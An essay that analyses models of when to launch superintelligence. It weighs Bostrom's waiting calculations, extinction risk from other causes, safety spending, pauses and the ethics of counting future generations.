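Very slow and very fast progress both shorten the wait, for opposite reasons. At 1% a year, the first year of waiting would lower a 50% risk by only half a point, which is too little to make up for the people who would die. At 90% a year, the risk soon becomes so low that there is little left to gain. The wait is longest in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years. (One entry in Bostrom's own table seems to be a slip. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

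Impatience usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value people place on the extra years of life that success would bring. In the worked example, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, and a 5% rate lengthens it to 12.5. But if success also makes life twice as good, impatient people want the better life sooner, and the wait falls to 6.7 years at a 3% rate and 5.7 at 5%.

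Some of the waits are so long that they amount to never launching. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive now, and none of them would live to benefit.

### A short pause near the end

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come late. Until developers have a system that could become a superintelligence, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall", and he therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing before deploying it.

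In his main version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. He includes impatience and his medium curvature, and calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, which differ in how far off the system is and how fast research goes before and after it arrives. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is between 0.3 and 4.1 years, and in half of the scenarios it is 1.3 years.

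Those lengths follow closely from his assumptions that the period of fastest progress lasts 3.6 months and that the next period ends at 1.3 years. His calculation mostly shows that it is best to stop waiting when progress slows down, and we have no evidence yet about when that will be. The best pause can also leave a great deal of risk. In his first scenario, where the system is available immediately, the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years, when the risk has fallen from 50% to about 26%.

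If people can also speed up the work before the pause, Bostrom finds that they often should. With five years to go and a starting risk of 20%, for example, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise be. But he assumes that the decision-maker can still stop after hurrying, which is doubtful if several companies are hurrying at once. Bostrom says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. A company with a three-month lead can't pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken, and by hurrying it may have made its rivals hurry too. The 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei recommends to the industry would cover most of Bostrom's period of fastest progress, while the 14 days that Anthropic has promised would cover an eighth of it.

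Ordinary medicine could lengthen the best pause by making it safer to wait. Suppose doctors had stopped ageing without superintelligence, and people already had a life expectancy of 1,400 years when the pause began. In the first scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise around that time, because AI just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or start wars. Doubling the death rate would modestly shorten most of the pauses.

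He also adds safety tests. In this version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and the starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. They run a test each time research has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, so developers can tell a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers stop waiting once a system looks safe. Testing improves the overall result in every scenario, but only if developers are willing to delay when their system fails.

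### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended. Governments might need intrusive powers to enforce a pause. It could also become permanent if people kept extending it.

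He considers a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is more likely to outlive its purpose or to exempt the army. A worldwide ban with inspections would be harder to evade by moving to another country, and for the same reason harder to end. He also suggests a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

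These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But he doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures is, and some of them, such as secret military projects and sudden jumps in capability, also result from racing. A fair comparison would weigh the harms of a badly run pause against those of a badly run race.

### One person's survival and humanity's

In Bostrom's model, the harm of waiting is that individual people die. Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligence, which Bostrom cites, is about humanity's survival instead. While we wait, we face a background risk of extinction from other causes, which superintelligence might remove. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise our chance of surviving the launch by only as much as that year's background risk would lower our chance of reaching it.

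The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the background hazard and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. If, for illustration, humanity's hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk again falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 0.9%. With one person's hazard of 2.5% a year, the figure is 19%, about the same as in Bostrom's model.

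Someone who wants humanity to survive would therefore accept only about a twentieth of the risk that would be best for people now alive. If the risk started at 50%, she would wait 38 years instead of 9.4, and at the death rate Bostrom uses, about 60% of people now alive would die before the launch. A builder who cared only about himself and one who cared equally about every living person would both accept the higher risk, so we can't tell from that choice which kind of builder he is.

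The gap also means that safety research can do less good than it seems to. Suppose builders will launch as soon as the risk falls below 19%, and a discovery halves it from 30% to 15%. Without the discovery they would have waited another four and a half years and launched at 19%, but now they launch at once at 15%. Most of the benefit goes into launching sooner, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

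### Wealth and longer lives

Builders often promise wealth as well as long life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the risks to illustrate the trade-off. In this model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio is already about six. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives become more valuable.

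In Jones's model, how long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He measures this with a curvature that applies to consumption, not to years of life. With a curvature of 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. With a curvature of 3, they should stop at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at any of these curvatures.

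A curvature of 2 or more also limits how good wealth can make a life. On Jones's figures for a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth would make the average American's life only one-sixth better. She should therefore accept at most a 14% risk of death to get it, and a person with a curvature of 3 should accept at most 8%.

Jones finds, however, that large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. He explains that gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Doubling everyone's remaining life without making anyone richer would justify a risk of up to 50%, if every year counts equally. If extra years also lose value, the limit falls. With Bostrom's kind of curvature at 0.8, it is 13%, slightly less than the 14% for unlimited wealth. A builder who expects AI to make people rich but not much longer-lived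 can justify only a fairly small risk to people who are already comfortable.

Tom Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extends Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and the safety gained by pausing or investing. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction to his results on pauses because his code had returned a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. With the corrected code, he finds that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. He left the original table in the paper, but it is unreliable.

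### Paying for safety

Spending more on safety research might reduce the risk faster than waiting alone. In the worked example, if the risk fell by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 3.4%. People now alive would gain another 320 years on average.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer if they care only about themselves. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

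How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Even so, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If it is 10%, a figure some builders have given, the best share under his equation is about 39%. Across a wide range of assumptions about the risk and the effectiveness of spending, the best share averages more than 8% and is at least 1% in most cases.

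Under the other baseline assumptions, even the first dollar of spending is wasted when the risk is below about 0.24%, and the threshold is higher if the money is spent less effectively. Effectiveness is also the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars can buy. But these results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis alone justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

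This is a strong argument from self-interest, but only for people acting together. Suppose each of 340 million Americans pays $850 a year, or 1% of GDP per person, and this lowers everyone's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. Each of them gets protection worth $10,000. But if only one of them pays, and her money reduces the risk proportionally, her own protection is worth about three thousandths of a cent. She would do better to keep the $850, even though she would be right to vote for a tax that made everyone pay. A company that pays for safety research faces a similar problem, since nearly all the people it protects are outside the company.

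## What it means to say that extinction is inevitable without AI

Whether launching advanced AI is a good bet depends on what would happen without it. Someone who says that extinction is inevitable without AI might mean that everyone alive today will eventually die, that some other danger will soon destroy civilisation, or that humanity will end one day, however far off. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence and would justify very different risks.

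### Who is claiming what

Bostrom's claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is about individual people. His evidence is that most people who ever lived are already dead and that the rest of us will die within a few decades. He also mentions the danger of extinction from other causes, which he expects new technologies to increase. But his baseline of 40 more years comes from ordinary life expectancy and doesn't account for that danger.

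In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He thinks some safety work is worthwhile, but he would accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI altogether. Like Bostrom, he is right that we are all going to die. He also says that advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent this, but he gives no evidence for that claim.

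Decker adds that if death itself is what's bad, its timing isn't a big deal. This undermines his own case, because people would still die eventually after a successful launch, and superintelligence could only delay their deaths. That delay is worth little if timing hardly matters, and if timing matters a great deal, so does the loss to a thirty-year-old killed by a failed launch. One of Decker's readers replied that if people now alive are the standard, "shuffling current deaths is a really big deal". Bostrom's calculation avoids this problem because it includes the years a launch might take away as well as those it might add.

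Neither writer has shown that humanity will end. Every earlier generation was mortal too, and humanity has lasted because people have children.

Scott Aaronson is willing to accept a 2% risk because he thinks much else threatens to wipe humanity out. In the online discussion of his own paper, Bostrom similarly warns that a big nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order could devastate civilisation before superintelligence arrives. Well-informed people disagree about these forecasts.

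Human extinction is inevitable only in the sense that humanity will end eventually. Hardly anyone argues for building superintelligence now on that ground, but it is tempting to treat a claim about the next century as if it were equally certain.

### An asteroid and the Sun

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will kill everyone in exactly one year, and only a superintelligence could deflect it. Suppose also that the superintelligence would do nothing about ageing. Successfully launching the superintelligence would then give people their ordinary 40 remaining years instead of one, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1/40, or 97.5%.

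That is about the same as the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model, but it is much more robust. It doesn't depend on anyone living to 1,400. A discount rate of 3% a year, which lowers Bostrom's figure to 44%, lowers this one only to about 95%. And a launch would be good for humanity as well as for its present members, since even a 1% chance of survival is better than none. (The builders should still use the year. If research is making the system safer every month, they should launch as late as they can while leaving time to deflect the asteroid.)

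The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If we could escape only with a superintelligence's help, extinction without AI would be just as certain as before, but there would be no hurry. If the Sun were the only danger, humanity could spend a thousand years on safety research without reducing its chance of escaping, so even a tiny reduction in the AI risk would justify the wait.

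What makes the desperate gamble reasonable in the asteroid case is therefore the lack of time, since extinction is certain in both.

### How likely is an early end?

The real dangers are less certain than the asteroid but could come much sooner than the death of the Sun. The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. If the dangers are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 7% over the century, or a little under 0.08% a year.

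Very little of that 7% comes from nature. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and natural ones at 1 in 10,000, according to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Most of the rest is his allowance for other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to treat the numbers as precise, since they are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude".

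Good evidence supports the low figure for natural dangers. Ord notes in *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, that *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 200,000 years. Humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting that long if the natural risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance if it were 1 in 100.

We have no such record for weapons and laboratories. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving from 1945 until now if the extinction risk had been 0.1% a year, and a 44% chance if it had been 1% a year. So our survival is only weak evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

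Later forecasters have mostly given lower figures than Ord. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, about half of it from AI. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, put it at 1%, a little over a third of it from AI. Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes gives a rough estimate of the risk from everything else, about 3% for the experts and 0.6% for the superforecasters.

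Economists have also estimated the risk of extinction, because they need to know how far to discount benefits that nobody may be alive to enjoy. The British government's Stern Review of climate change used 0.1% a year, according to the online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The essay also reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high.

A hazard of 0.1% a year is therefore near the top of these estimates. Ord's figures also include catastrophes that leave survivors but permanently ruin their prospects, so his figure for extinction alone should be lower. A nuclear war, for example, might kill most people without killing everybody.

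"Without AI" is ambiguous too. Some of the danger from engineered pandemics may come from AI that is not superintelligent but can help people make biological weapons. A society that kept building more capable systems and stopped just short of superintelligence might therefore face more danger than one that stopped earlier.

### One person's 40 years

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds very little to each person's existing risk of death. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has a yearly risk of death of 2.5%. Adding 0.1% raises it to 2.6%, which reduces her expected remaining life to about 38.5 years (1 ÷ 0.026), a year and a half less.

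A superintelligence that removed this danger but did nothing about ageing would give her back that year and a half, and so justify at most a 3.8% chance of catastrophe. If it stopped ageing but left the danger of extinction unchanged, she could expect 583 years, and the break-even risk would be 93%. (Bostrom gets his figure of 1,400 years by tacitly assuming that the other dangers to humanity become negligible.) So the personal argument for the gamble depends almost entirely on stopping ageing.

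Catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity make little difference here. One that killed half of us every two hundred years on average would reduce her 40 years to about 36. For other dangers to threaten her as much as age and ordinary illness do, humanity would need a 92% chance of dying out within a century, far above any of these estimates.

### Humanity now or humanity later

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year looks worse from humanity's point of view. If the risk never changes, extinction is certain in the long run, with a 99.3% chance that it happens within 5,000 years. Yet humanity would still last another 1,000 years on average, which is a long time to build a superintelligence carefully.

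Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that success would end all the other dangers. Humanity then has an 80% chance of survival if it launches now. If it waits fifty years, it has a 95.1% chance of getting that far, and it must then survive the launch. So waiting gives the better chance if

*0.951 × (1 − later AI risk) > 0.80*

which is true if the later risk is below about 16%. Safety research would have to lower the risk by less than 0.5% a year to achieve that. The result changes with the size of the other dangers:

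| Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | Chance of dying out during a 50-year wait | The AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 39% | no reduction is enough |

Someone who believes in a yearly risk of 1% should therefore be in much more of a hurry. But even he should wait ten years if that would bring the AI risk below 11.5%. And if superintelligence left the other dangers unchanged, humanity would face them for those fifty years whether or not it launched superintelligence, so waiting wouldn't reduce its chance of survival.

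The personal argument leads to a different answer because most people now alive would die during a fifty-year wait. A builder who says that AI must come soon because humanity is in danger, and cites the 170,000 people who die every day, is using evidence for the personal argument to support a claim about humanity's survival.

### The time of perils

The hazard may not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a dangerous period after they acquire the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this period are then fairly safe. Philosophers use the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that we are in such a period now. Many people who think AI could save humanity assume something like it.

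For the sake of humanity's survival, launching superintelligence is worth a risk of extinction only if success would make later centuries safer than this one. A simple model shows why. If humanity runs the same risk *r* of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is four centuries when *r* is 20%, and 999 when *r* is 0.1%. Suppose that *r* is 20% now. If a successful launch lowered it to 10%, humanity could expect nine more centuries instead of four, and the break-even risk for the launch would be 56%. If it lowered *r* to 1%, the break-even risk would be 96%. If *r* stayed at 20%, the break-even risk would be zero.

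In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this model to criticise people who believe both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable. If every century carries a 20% risk, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only a tenth of a century, because the survivors face the same 20% risk in the next century. The same cut would be worth about 16 centuries if the risk fell to 0.1% per century after two centuries, but less than half a century if it took twenty centuries to fall.

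He compares two people who have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and will probably have a long and happy life if she survives, so she should do almost anything to improve her chances. The other faces it every day for a year, so he has practically no hope of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

Thorstad doubts that the danger of extinction will pass quickly. People who think the danger is high usually blame new technology, but later technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that this hope is vague and that the improvements we can foresee are too small. For example, a united world would have more reason than separate countries to prevent extinction, because a country counts only the harm to its own people. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population,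 so unity would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to them, and the risk needs to fall by much more than a factor of seven.

Thorstad also considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards us, and Ord thinks that we would be better off not developing it.

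None of this refutes the builders' argument, because Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers that possibility, distinguishing dangers that accumulate over time, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers we face once, such as the arrival of superintelligence. If we survive the launch, the danger from it may be over, and a benevolent superintelligence with no rivals might then remove the other dangers. The essay gives a 5 to 10% chance that something, whether AI or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked about the figure's source, the writer said it was a subjective judgement.

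The essay also objects to relying on a single hazard rate when we don't know the right one. Suppose that 0.1% a year and 0.01% a year are equally likely to be correct. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be right. If we use only Stern's rate of 0.1%, the chance is less than one in 22,000.

So superintelligence could end the time of perils, but it would need a great deal of power. To permanently stop anyone from making a new weapon, it or its controllers would have to watch and overrule every government and laboratory on Earth. Some people fear that a small group will use this same power to rule everyone else forever. A builder who hopes to save humanity this way should count that danger as well as the chance that the AI kills us.

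### Is never building it the right comparison?

Even the best-known opponents of building superintelligence now don't want humanity to go without it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, and say it would be a great tragedy if nobody ever created minds smarter than ours. Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from people genetically engineered to be exceptionally intelligent. Showing that launching now is better than never launching therefore doesn't answer them, though Bostrom's models of waiting come closer to doing so.

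"Now or never" also conflicts with the builders' claim that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. If that is true, people will get it from another company, with whatever cures and dangers it brings. So a builder can't say both that his work is saving everyone from old age and that it makes no difference to the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sick and dying people very likely have a better chance if humanity backs off from superintelligence. Doctors can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines, narrowly focused AI can speed up their research, and people who die too soon can have their brains preserved. How good these alternatives need to be depends on *p*. Suppose each person they rescue also gets 1,400 years. If a launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the alternatives would do better if they rescued just over 2% of people now alive. If the chance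 were 10%, they would have to rescue about 90%. So for anyone who shares the builders' lower estimates, the alternatives are unlikely to replace superintelligence. They matter more because they could save people while humanity waits for a safer one.

Medicine is the simplest case. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting 9.4 years and launching at a risk of 19%. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the best wait would be about 15 years, and the risk at launch would be 10%. A longer wait might make sense even before the treatment is ready. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. We could then wait fifty years for superintelligence with fewer deaths than in ten years at today's rates.

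Bostrom doubts this route mainly because the science is moving slowly. A cancer vaccine would save many lives, but a seventy-year-old who avoids cancer can still get heart disease or dementia, so medicine would have to stop ageing itself to add centuries to people's lives. One commenter complains that Bostrom works out the effects of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is in the next few decades. The criticism is fair, because the paper's urgency comes from deaths that the breakthrough might prevent.

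### Preserving the dead

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Other methods preserve the brain with chemicals such as formaldehyde. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved by either method. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. If so, people who die and are properly preserved before the AI is launched could still benefit from it.

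Bostrom's table lists an immediate launch as the best choice when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Another commenter calls this recommendation absurd if preserved people have a high chance of revival. We assume that everyone who dies is preserved, and that a failed launch destroys the preserved along with the living. On Bostrom's figures, waiting is then better than launching at once if more than about 54% of the preserved could be revived after a successful launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, a 50% chance of revival would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 17.

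In the discussion, Bostrom grants that current methods may already preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades. But he objects that almost nobody signs up, partly because people don't want to leave everyone they know and wake up in another age. This is a serious objection for the world as a whole, since preservation can't save people who don't use it. But it doesn't excuse a builder who wants to live forever, because he can sign up whatever other people do.

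The low uptake of cryonics may also suggest that people who won't pay for a small chance of a very long life wouldn't want to risk everybody's life for a larger one. But perhaps they don't believe that cryonics works, or have never looked into it. A third commenter argues more broadly that our societies give extreme longevity no priority, and that they would if most people wanted it.

### Narrower AI

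Critics also accuse Bostrom of assuming we must choose between a superintelligence that can solve nearly everything and no progress at all. One argues that AI less independent and general than superintelligence could bring very ambitious benefits, including better judgement about which risks to take next.

A system that only predicts how molecules behave can't take over the world, but it also can't run a hospital trial or decide what to study. Enabling it to do more of a scientist's job makes it more useful, but also more like the AI its builders fear. The critic admits that his proposal might count as superintelligence on some definitions. It still gives us a reason to find out how much the safer systems can achieve before we accept a 10% risk to get the rest.

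### A pause that never ends

A plan to build superintelligence later can fail because people keep postponing it. Bostrom suggests two ways this might happen without anyone ever deciding to make the pause permanent. In the first, people act like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. They say "not today" when the launch date arrives, and again on the next date. The second could happen even if everyone is rational. The people in charge may always be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades suits them. By the time it no longer does, younger people with the same reasons for delay have replaced them.

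The calculation can include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives people 700 years on average, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. If the pause becomes permanent, they get only their ordinary 40. Waiting is still better unless a permanent ban is more than about 24% likely. For humanity as a whole, suppose a fifty-year wait would cut the AI risk from 20% to 5%, while other dangers add a risk of 0.1% a year. Even if we treat a permanent ban as no better than extinction, the wait is worthwhile unless such a ban is more than about 11% likely.

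But a ban isn't as bad as extinction, because people can repeal it. To be permanent, it would have to outlast every government that might repeal it. One commenter on Bostrom's paper doubts that any regime could prevent superintelligence for long before collapsing, and concludes that there is no rush for anyone concerned with the long-term future. That is little comfort to a man of eighty, who would probably die before a thirty-year ban ended.

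Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the date. The design of a pause therefore matters, because a treaty that expires unless governments renew it would be harder to prolong by neglect than one that lasts until they agree to end it. Governments could still choose to renew it every time, though.

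## Whether future generations count

A thirty-year ban on superintelligence might be good for humanity but deprive an eighty-year-old man of his only chance of a cure. Whether the ban would be right on balance depends on whether we count only people who already exist (the person-affecting view) or possible future people too (the impersonal view). People who hold different views on this can disagree about whether to launch superintelligence even if they agree on every probability.

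*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a forum post, gives the example of a 55-year-old who can have superintelligence today, with a 50% chance that it kills everyone, or in 70 years, with a 1% chance. She would be 125 by then, so if she waits, she can expect only an ordinary old age. If she launches today, she has a 50% chance of a much longer life, worth 700 years on average if success brings Bostrom's 1,400. But launching today also cuts humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 99% to 50%. The post calls this gamble abhorrent from humanity's point of view because it risks "quadrillions upon quadrillions" of future lives.

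The post labels the two attitudes selfish and altruistic. According to a reply underneath, the real divide is between people who give the distant future great weight and people who don't. The arithmetic supports the reply. On Bostrom's figures, the average person alive today could expect 700 years of life if AI is launched now and about 270 if it is launched in 70 years, because only 17% of people would live to see the later date. Someone who cared equally about every living person would therefore be as willing to flip the coin as the 55-year-old. A ten-year-old with an even chance of reaching eighty would do better to wait, even if she cared only about herself.

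If the risk from AI fell by the same proportion each year, from 50% to 1% over the 70 years, launching after about nine years, at a risk of 30%, would be best for people now alive. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year, would wait about sixty years, until the risk from AI was below 2%.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. Even on his most cautious assumptions, every second of delay loses a hundred trillion potential lives. He still put safety first, because a delay would lose only a small part of the very long future that extinction would eliminate.

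Suppose humanity's future could last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of that value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it on average, or ten million years' worth, so it would be worth waiting up to ten million years for that reduction. In a note to his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarizes his older paper as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they make extinction less likely.

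By the same reasoning, a fifty-year delay to superintelligence would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in twenty million. In practice, the delay would have to lower the risk by far more, because other dangers could end humanity during the wait. On the impersonal view, those dangers are almost the only reason not to wait, since the deaths of about 62 million people every year hardly affect the result.

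The expected-value argument applies even if humanity never leaves Earth. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth, with a steady population and hundred-year lifespans. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 500 million lives on average.

But that reduction would apparently also be worth letting 400 million living people die, which few people can accept. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that if every possible person counts, everyone alive becomes a rounding error, which he calls "a ghastly moral stance". He is right that the impersonal view can require almost any sacrifice from the living if nothing else limits it. Most people who care about future generations do accept other limits, such as a rule against killing, and they can still consider extinction much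 worse than eight billion deaths.

A more practical objection, from the reply to the forum post, is that people are so bad at predicting anything more than about twenty years ahead that we can ignore all but one of the future generations. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the year 2200, but not to ignore extinction, whose long-term effects are unusually easy to predict. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted his paper, argues similarly that governments can rarely see far enough ahead to plan for the next century, but they do know that a country has no future if all its people are dead.

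### Does anybody lose by not being born?

The philosophical case for the person-affecting view starts from the idea that to benefit someone is to make them better off than they would otherwise have been. A person who is never conceived isn't badly off, because there is no such person. It seems to follow that creating a happy person benefits nobody and that failing to create one harms nobody. This fits our usual view that couples who decide against having children haven't wronged a child.

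This argument is hard to reconcile with what most of us think about unhappy lives. Most of us think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live a short life in agony. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, it is hard to see why a wonderful life should count for nothing. Defenders answer that the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while a happy child who never existed would have none. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that it would be better to have no more children at all, because some future children are bound to suffer terribly and the happiness of the others couldn't count in favour of creating them. The philosopher David Benatar accepts that conclusion, but hardly any builders of AI do.

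A strict person-affecting view also excludes children who are certain to be born. Someone who plants a bomb in a nursery, timed to go off in ten years, does something terrible to the children it will kill, though none of them exists yet. We could fix the view by counting everyone who will exist whatever we do. The revised view counts the children in the nursery, but it adds little to the case against risking extinction. A launch that kills everyone today also prevents next year's children from existing, so the view doesn't count them.

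Torres distinguishes "equivalence views", on which only the process of dying out is bad, from "further-loss views" like Parfit's, on which the loss of the future is also bad. On an equivalence view, nothing bad would happen if everybody freely decided to have no children. A smaller group, including Benatar, thinks humanity's absence would be an improvement, though nearly all of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

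Torres leans towards the equivalence view but still wants strong measures to prevent human extinction, because eight billion violent deaths would be the worst catastrophe possible. If people saw it coming, they would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, since nobody could comfort them by saying that it wasn't the end of the world. Even if future people don't count, then, a builder still has to show that a chance of longer lives justifies a risk of killing everyone, and an equivalence theorist may well deny that.

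Besides the loss of future happy lives, philosophers list further losses from extinction, including the end of science, art and the memory of the dead. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and that much of what we care about now would lose its point if we knew that nobody would follow us. A mathematician, for example, wants other people to build on her proof. If extinction defeats that wish, it is bad for someone who already exists. So even on a person-affecting view, the end of humanity may harm living people beyond the years of life they lose.

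### If AI took our place

The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count, but denies that this justifies delaying AI. An AI that wiped us out would survive us and might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, with minds that think and feel, whereas an asteroid would leave a dead planet. A utilitarian who cares about happiness, whoever has it, has no basic reason to prefer human minds to artificial ones. In Barnett's view, "Astronomical Waste" therefore doesn't straightforwardly apply to AI, and the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for our own species.

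He agrees that our extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive. But he says that if living people are the ones who matter, they have good reason to want AI sooner because of what it could do for medicine, unless they are unusually cautious or think it will probably kill them. Bostrom's model gives this argument some support, since launching is often the better choice in it while the risk is still substantial.

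Barnett grants that someone could argue AIs won't be conscious, or will care less than we do about others' happiness. He thinks that people who want a delay have rarely given evidence for this, and that we should suspend judgement until they do. One critic replied that it is also a strong claim to say an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours, and that Barnett had merely shifted the burden of proof. Barnett answered that the uncertainty applies to both positions.

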